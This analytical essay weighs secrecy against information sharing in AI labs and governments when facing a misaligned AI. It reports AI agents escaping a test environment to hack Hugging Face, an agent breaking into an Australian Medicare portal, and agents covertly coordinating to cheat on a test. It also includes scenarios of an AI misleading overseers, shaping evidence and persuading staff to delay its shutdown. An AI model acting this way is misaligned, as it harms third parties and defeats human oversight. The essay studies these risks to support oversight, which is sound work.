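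Weights are also very large, so limiting the speed of outgoing connections gives a monitoring team time to notice a transfer. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to leave. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule requiring two people to approve some actions. Its policy at the time still did not require those protections to withstand sophisticated insiders.

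Training methods are harder to protect than model weights, because an idea that saves a competitor a year of work may fit into a paragraph, and the people who improve it have to understand it. RAND's recommendations on protecting weights therefore can't settle how many researchers should see one another's results. A company that restricted each method to the people working on it would lose less in each theft, but would probably make more mistakes that a colleague could have caught.

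### Warnings and dismissals

Some of the most important information in these companies is about what their own models have done. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that months before OpenAI's agents caused serious incidents in 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time.

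In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. Wider access inside OpenAI would not have changed the executives' answer, because they already had the warning. Someone outside the company with authority to delay a test might have changed it, but would first have needed to hear about the problem.

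OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific.

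The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In an open letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

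Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to talk to an evaluator and still reveal something the permission did not cover. Korbak's account fits this possibility, since it describes a complaint about how he communicated. Outsiders cannot judge, because nobody has published what the researchers sent, what METR already had, or which policy they broke. Details of how agents escaped would have been what METR was there to study, whereas a training method would have exposed a trade secret to a few more people.

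The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They have a stake in the dispute, but their claim is plausible. After the Fort Hood shooting, the Intelligence Community Review Panel found that officers who feared a reprimand held back information they were probably allowed to use. An employee who knows that OpenAI dismissed three people over contact with an outside evaluator, but not what they did wrong, will find it safest to say less. OpenAI could reduce this harm without revealing any secret by explaining which kinds of disclosure it forbids.

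The law gives such employees only narrow protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible colleague. It does not list nonprofit evaluators among the recipients. Snowden's critics similarly distinguished between going to an inspector general and going to a newspaper, though METR differs from a newspaper because OpenAI had invited it in.

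### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage while only its developer is using it. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, which an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check. Apollo Research therefore wanted access equivalent to an employee's. Its business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from that conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

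Anthropic accepted much of the argument, and in October 2026 it gave six METR staff employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help malicious people or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see that material and report their conclusions. This makes METR a hub, as in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model of criminal organisations, because a few people see information from many parts of the company and everyone else receives their conclusions. Six extra people add very little to the risk of theft at a company with thousands of employees, although any one of them would be an attractive target for a spy.

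Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first large test of these terms came within weeks, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The question matters to anyone worried that AI systems will improve faster than people can supervise them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

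That is a good reason, and it shows how a single fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. If a technique had doubled the speed of research, a regulator and every competitor would want to know. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Having METR warn readers about what Anthropic has removed is better than the arrangement at the CIA, where the officers who had to warn readers about doubtful sources would discredit their own work by doing so.

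The redactions still leave a large gap. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. An outside expert would most want to examine this ambiguous evidence, because they might interpret it differently. Without access to it, the public can believe the conclusions only as far as it trusts METR's judgement.

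OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

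Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

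NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

An agreed scope protects trade secrets well but is poor at catching unexpected problems, because somebody has to decide in advance where the problems might be. The investigator in the Fort Hood case did not ask for Hasan's later messages because he didn't know they existed. An evaluator with an employee's search access might find a problem that neither side had thought to include. A more limited compromise would be to let evaluators search an index of the company's incident records and ask for whatever looks relevant, with a public count of refused requests.

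### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

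The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
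| September 11 | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials heard | 92 |

The delay had three parts, each with a different cause. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had records of the breach but apparently had not noticed it. It found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of past agent runs. This monitoring failure resembles the FBI's failure to review the logs of Hanssen's searches.

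For at least 29 days after that, OpenAI did not tell Services Australia what it knew. This delay is the hardest part to defend, because the agency could have closed the hole as soon as it heard, and anybody else who found the hole in the meantime could have used it. A private email would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's weights or methods. The company could have sent one early even if it still needed time to confirm what the agent had done, and it could have held back a public announcement until after the repair to avoid helping criminals. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, counted from the day they tell the maker.

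The content of OpenAI's eventual message was adequate. It explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

But the company sent this message to an address for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before it reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right about OpenAI, but his own government caused the last part of the delay. A named contact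 on each side would have prevented most of the government's part.

The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. By then officials had their own reasons to control the news, and the public, whose health agency was involved, learned of it last.

### What companies promise to report

AI companies share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

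Pooling reports of attacks is useful. Suppose each of six companies has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a new way of tricking models in the week it appears. Any one company will usually miss it, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the six will notice it and can warn the others. The companies also all want to stop outside attackers, so each loses little by sharing such a report.

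A company has less incentive to report that its own agent has misbehaved, because the report would embarrass it in front of its competitors. The agreement is voluntary, and the forum cannot punish a member that stays silent. Sharing among members also does not inform victims outside the industry. Services Australia, for example, would not have received a message sent only to Google and Anthropic.

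Governments had already obtained broader promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to work towards sharing information and to protect unreleased model weights from insiders. They may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for reporting an incident. OpenAI's home government is that of the United States, so the company could keep the commitments without informing Services Australia.

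According to Anthropic, the leading AI companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the US government has also been developing a process that could influence how companies build and use advanced AI, but many of its details are confidential. Some confidentiality is reasonable if officials are discussing how to attack a model. But the secrecy also means that a hospital or a foreign government cannot tell which dangers American officials already know about.

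Binding rules on reporting incidents have gaps. California's 2025 act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But it defines a loss of control as one that causes death or injury, so a quiet break-in at a statistics portal would probably not count on that ground. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those reports go to European regulators, who may be unable to repair a server in Canberra.

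Intelligence agencies use a "tear line" to warn people without revealing secrets. An officer writes a warning that makes sense by itself above the line and puts the sensitive details below it for a smaller group of readers. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was much like the upper part of such a report, since it described the flaw but left out everything about how the company had trained the model. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could require companies to send a similar message within days of discovering a breach.

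## Applying the tradeoff to a capable AI adversary

Nobody has yet observed a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, working against an organisation for months while the staff tried to coordinate a response. Conclusions about how need-to-know and need-to-share would perform in such a contest therefore rest on argument, and are only as reliable as their assumptions.

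### What the argument assumes

Suppose a misaligned AI already works inside the organisations that would have to stop it. It drafts their reports, searches their files and answers their staff's questions. It reads far faster than any person, argues persuasively, and runs as thousands of copies, all pursuing the same aim. The staff can still switch it off if enough of them agree to.

Much of this already happens. AI agents read company mail and code, and one model commonly runs as many copies. Experiments show that models can change people's opinions, but not that they can persuade an official to commit a crime. Copies have also cooperated without permission. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a group of OpenAI's models set up a secret message board to swap ideas for cheating on a test, and that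 staff did not notice for weeks. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies from supposedly secure test environments.

It is much less certain that an AI would hold one unintended aim steadily and pursue it through all its copies. An AI can cheat on a test without having a long plan or being hostile to its developer. If real systems turn out to be misaligned in many unrelated ways, their copies will often get in one another's way, and an organisation will have many unreliable insiders instead of one patient adversary. The assumption that people can still switch the AI off matters just as much, because if they can't, no rule about secrets would help them.

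### The case for tighter compartments

A defensive plan is most useful while the adversary doesn't know about it. If staff write on a shared drive that they will withdraw the AI from a project on Friday, and the AI searches that drive as part of its job, the AI has until Friday to persuade their managers to cancel the withdrawal.

Warnings about the facts that prompted the plan need less secrecy than the plan itself. If the AI left two failures out of a test report, people can still use that fact after the AI learns that they have noticed. The AI may behave more carefully from then on, which is a real loss, but it cannot undo the omission.

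Persuasion is another reason to limit who knows about a plan, because the AI might persuade anyone who knows about the Friday withdrawal to obstruct it. Even a loyal administrator may delay a shutdown order if he comes to believe it is a mistake, and the wider his access, the more he can delay.

Compartments between people achieve little if the same AI serves all of them. Agencies designed compartments for human readers, who remember what they read and take it home, but an AI that summarises documents for ten compartments has a copy working in each. An organisation would have to divide the AI's access before dividing its staff's, and would then lose much of the AI's ability to combine scattered facts.

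### The case for wider sharing

An adversarial AI that works for several companies and governments will leave signs of misbehaviour in all of them, and each sign will probably have an innocent explanation. Nobody can see the pattern from inside one organisation. This is the problem of scattered clues again, except that the AI may have read more of the clues than any of the defenders.

An AI can also lie more easily to people who cannot compare notes. It can tell the security team that the lawyers have approved an exception, and tell the lawyers that the security team asked for it. Human liars do this too, and get caught when the two sides talk. Suppose the AI has told ten offices ten incompatible stories. There are 45 pairs of offices, and if each pair has a 5 per cent chance of discussing the matter in a given week, the chance that at least one contradiction is discovered that week is 90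 per cent. If compartment rules prevent these conversations, the chance is zero. German intelligence kept London deceived about the Dutch radios partly because the people who had doubts never shared them with each other.

A METR staff member described a mild version of this isolation in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR was preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, using confidential answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, which left no room to discover problems nobody had thought of. For months, only a "tiny silo" inside METR could see and discuss all the answers. When the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more people, new considerations and framings came up immediately. In a related exercise, the silo was a single employee,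 who spent three weeks concealing what they knew in meetings with a manager.

As far as anyone knows, no AI was deceiving METR, but the secrecy still made METR's thinking worse. An AI that tried would have found it easier to deceive that one employee than a group of colleagues who could argue about what they had heard.

Wider sharing also depends on the AI, though. If two offices compare notes by email and the AI summarises their emails, it can influence what each office believes the other wrote.

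### Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that AI companies were developing America's most important defence secrets but guarding them as an ordinary start-up would. Thousands of people across the companies could see the key training methods, but probably only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. He wanted the companies to vet those people, divide them into strict compartments and watch them closely. He thought only the government could protect the secrets well enough against a determined Chinese effort.

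Aschenbrenner argued that security was worth having even if it slowed research, as some people feared. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown on its own may lose to its rivals, so each company skimps on security. But the country is better off making 90 per cent as much progress and keeping it secret than letting China copy everything. He also wanted to protect the lead for safety reasons, because a country a year or two ahead can stop to fix a dangerous system, while one only a month ahead probably can't.

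The argument is good about theft but weaker about the drawbacks of secrecy, because the 10 per cent is an illustration and the slowdown would affect more than the race with China. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025) predicts that security strong enough to withstand a state would slow safety research "a lot", along with everything else. A longer lead is less useful if the people meant to use it cannot show their work to others who might find mistakes in it.

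Aschenbrenner's historical example can also support the case for sharing. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, which showed that it would work in a reactor. A few months later in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly. The Germans had no other result to check his against, so they turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their bomb project. Secrecy helped the Americans, but if every laboratory kept its tests of a dangerous AI to itself, defenders would be in Bothe's position, with no other results to check their own against.

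Aschenbrenner called security the first line of defence against misaligned AI, because a developer could build and test a dangerous system on computers with no outside connection. This isolation might contain the AI, but it would not keep the staff's plans from an AI that works alongside them in the same sealed building.

*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) criticizes Aschenbrenner's framing rather than the security measures. It calls his account "performative", meaning that describing AI as a national weapon encourages governments to treat it as one and so helps create the race he fears. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to eliminate threats to all humanity when the language of national security prevailed. This argument does not refute the claim that spies are stealing secrets, but it matters for an AI adversary because a misaligned system would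 threaten Beijing as well as Washington, and each government would want the other to hear its warnings.

Some of what the speaker asked for in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is under way. He co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working out how American AI companies could reach the highest of RAND's five security levels within three years, if they choose to.

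### Secrecy inside the company in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. When a model called Agent-2 turns out to be dangerous, OpenBrain limits knowledge of the model's full abilities to an "elite silo" of the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials. The silo also includes Chinese spies, who have been at OpenBrain for years and soon help steal the model.

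The government then demands security clearances for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and people with suspect politics, but one spy remains. It also removes or sidelines some people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing that they will talk. Britain's AI Security Institute, which expected to see new models before deployment, hears nothing because OpenBrain has defined deployment as public release.

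By September the company depends on Agent-4, a misaligned AI that also runs its cybersecurity. Researchers notice several anomalies. Each could be the usual unpredictability of AI, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. They write a memo, but the company's leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Outside oversight begins only after a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*.

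The scenario has two endings, which depend on whether a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 or 6 to 4 to slow down. If the committee keeps using it, Agent-4's successor learns from the company's messages and email what would alarm or reassure the committee, and arranges the evidence accordingly. Officials who handle secrets get separate copies trained to keep them, but those copies pass important information to the others. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain cuts off the copies' shared memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The isolated copies can no longer keep their accounts consistent (*AI 2027*).

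In the safer ending, OpenBrain applies need-to-know to the AI and need-to-share to the people. This approach is useful, but OpenBrain could take it only because humans still controlled the shared memory when it acted.

A story cannot show that secrecy causes disaster, because its writers choose what happens. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which makes the events more carefully considered but not more likely to be true. The story does not even show that informing people is enough to prevent disaster, since both committees hear the same warning from the same researchers and one ignores it.

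Readers have also taken opposite lessons from AI 2027. Those who remember the theft of Agent-2 will want tighter compartments, while those who remember the memo will want looser ones. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that many people read the scenario as a warning about competition with China and not about unsafe AI. Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, told an interviewer he didn't know whether the government could pause if an AI seemed to be getting out of control.

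### From a scenario to a plan for open research

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since come out in favour of openness. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo presented this as a proposal, not a forecast, in an interview recorded that month and summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

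Under the group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), the United States and China would inspect each other's AI research, and nearly all of it would be public. Model weights would stay secret even from the researchers. The plan compares this with two more closed arrangements in which research continues, and guesses how many of the methods would reach secret projects elsewhere:

| Arrangement | Who could examine the research | Methods that would leak |
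|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site; outsiders get edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

The group calls these estimates very rough and says it has no security experts. If the estimates are even roughly right, keeping research inside a secure site but letting the researchers go home would reduce leakage only from two-thirds to about half, because people remember what they have learned. A large reduction would require confining the researchers, and outsiders would then have to trust whatever the auditors inside report.

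The group prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than it fears secret projects. If only a company's staff understand its newest system, officials have to take advice from people who profit from that system. Publication lets academics and competitors look for flaws in claims that a system is safe. It also weakens the motive to race, since a company gains little from a discovery that its rivals see the same day.

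*Total research transparency would be nice* supports full transparency but concedes that it would wipe out enormously valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. If the AI itself is the adversary, it can also read whatever the public reads. General knowledge of how to build safer systems should remain useful even then, but the details of how a company plans to respond next week would not. Publication is also permanent, so a government that opened everything could not reverse the decision if it regretted it.

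### Secret access as a route to a coup

Forethought, a research organisation, worries about the people who have access to the secret. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), it argues that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work, so a few leaders might no longer need their consent. One danger the paper identifies is exclusive access, in which a handful of people at a company or in a government can secretly use far more capable systems than anyone else. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems, and more people to know what those systems can do.

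Someone can know that a dangerous system exists, what it can do and who is using it without being able to run it, so sharing this information need not give more people the chance to misuse the system. In the safer ending of *AI 2027*, the general public can't use the AI, and the members of the oversight committee can all see how each of them has used it, so none of them can secretly get its help against the others.

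A comment on Forethought's post argues that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the job and can't easily have other people check it, which would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. Both the plotter and the misaligned AI would benefit from a secret group that includes the AI and excludes anyone likely to object. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a group from an honest team making confidential plans to contain the AI.

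### One weak sign at each of three organisations

Suppose a developer, an insurance company and a government agency all use the same AI, and it has begun to play down bad news about itself. At the developer, it drafted a test report that left out two failures. At the insurer, it summarised staff complaints about itself and made them sound milder than they were. At the agency, it told a minister that an outside review had found nothing wrong, although the review had raised a doubt.

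Suppose each organisation starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that the AI is deliberately misleading people, and that each sign is five times as likely if it is than if it is making ordinary mistakes. The odds after k independent signs are

(1/99) × 5^k

One sign raises the suspicion to about 5 per cent, two raise it to 20 per cent, and three raise it to 56 per cent. All three organisations would take the AI off sensitive work if the suspicion reached 50 per cent. Each organisation has 100 people it could tell about the problem, and the AI has a 1 per cent chance of persuading any one person who knows about a plan to obstruct it.

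| Rule | Suspicion at each organisation | People who know the plan | Chance that the AI persuades one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 56% | 300 | 95% |
| Strict compartments | 5% | Nobody, because there is no plan | None |
| Mixed rule | 56% | 6 | 6% |

Under **full sharing**, staff at all three organisations post what they have seen in a common workspace. Somebody notices the resemblance within a day, and they agree to meet on Friday to arrange the suspension. The AI helps to run the workspace, so it reads the posts and the plan. Before Friday, it tells everyone that one faulty template caused all three errors. If they believe it, the three signs count as only one and their suspicion falls back to 5 per cent. The explanation might be true, but three hundred people are now reading it from the same source.

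Under strict compartments, each organisation investigates alone and asks the AI what went wrong. It tells the developer that there was a software fault, the insurer that a clerk made a mistake, and the agency that the review was changed late. Each explanation is plausible on its own. Together they would look odd, because the same kind of error seems to have three unrelated causes, but nobody hears all three. Each organisation has kept its defences secret but sees no reason to use them.

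Under the mixed rule, each organisation sends the others a short warning that says what the AI did and when, but not what anyone plans to do about it. Named contacts who knew one another before the trouble began then meet in person, bringing the original complaints, the test results and the outside review instead of the AI's summaries. They confirm that the three errors had no common template. Two people from each organisation plan the suspension without putting the details on any system the AI can read, and tell everyone else when it happens.

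### How the mixed rule fails

The mixed rule does best in the table partly because the example suits it. The three signs are independent, the contacts can check them, and the warnings reach people who want to listen.

Leaving out details makes a warning safer to circulate but harder to judge. A reader who learns only that two other organisations have seen "misleading reports" cannot tell whether one bad template caused them all, so she cannot choose between the 5 and 56 per cent figures. The contacts can settle the question if they meet, but then everyone else has to rely on their conclusion.

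The number of warnings can also mislead. Suppose ordinary mistakes give an organisation a 4 per cent chance of seeing a warning sign in a month, and deliberate deception would raise that to 20 per cent. If 100 organisations share warnings, they should expect about four a month when nothing is wrong. Three warnings are therefore reassuring if all 100 organisations looked, but alarming if only three did. A warning system has to record who looked and found nothing, although these reports are tedious to make and easy to neglect.

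Meeting in person keeps the AI out of the conversation, but it can still affect the evidence people bring. In the example, people had written the complaints and the outside review themselves. In an organisation where the AI writes most of the first drafts, two people who compare their documents may confirm only that it gave them both the same information. Some facts will have no human witness. Meeting in person will also be slow, and an organisation that has never practised working without the AI may be unable to arrange even one meeting.

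If the AI reads the warnings, it learns which conduct people noticed, however carefully the warnings are worded. It may also guess that a plan exists when six senior people clear their diaries for the same afternoon. The organisations could hide the warnings from the AI too, but only by sending them to fewer people.

Companies may not send the warnings. A developer that warns its customers admits that its product may be deceiving them, and a false alarm would cost it sales. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made in September 2026 as voluntary. A customer has less to lose by speaking up, so it would be a mistake to route all warnings through the developer.

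The rule also gives six people a secret they can abuse. They could use the danger from the AI as an excuse to shut out colleagues, or one of them could be wrong and persuade the other five. Forethought's argument suggests that somebody outside the group should at least know that it exists, who belongs to it and when it must account for its actions. The group could publish its plan soon after carrying it out, when secrecy has lost most of its value. But if the AI remained a threat for years, the six would always have a plausible reason to postpone publication, and the people they answered to would have to judge that reason without seeing the plan.
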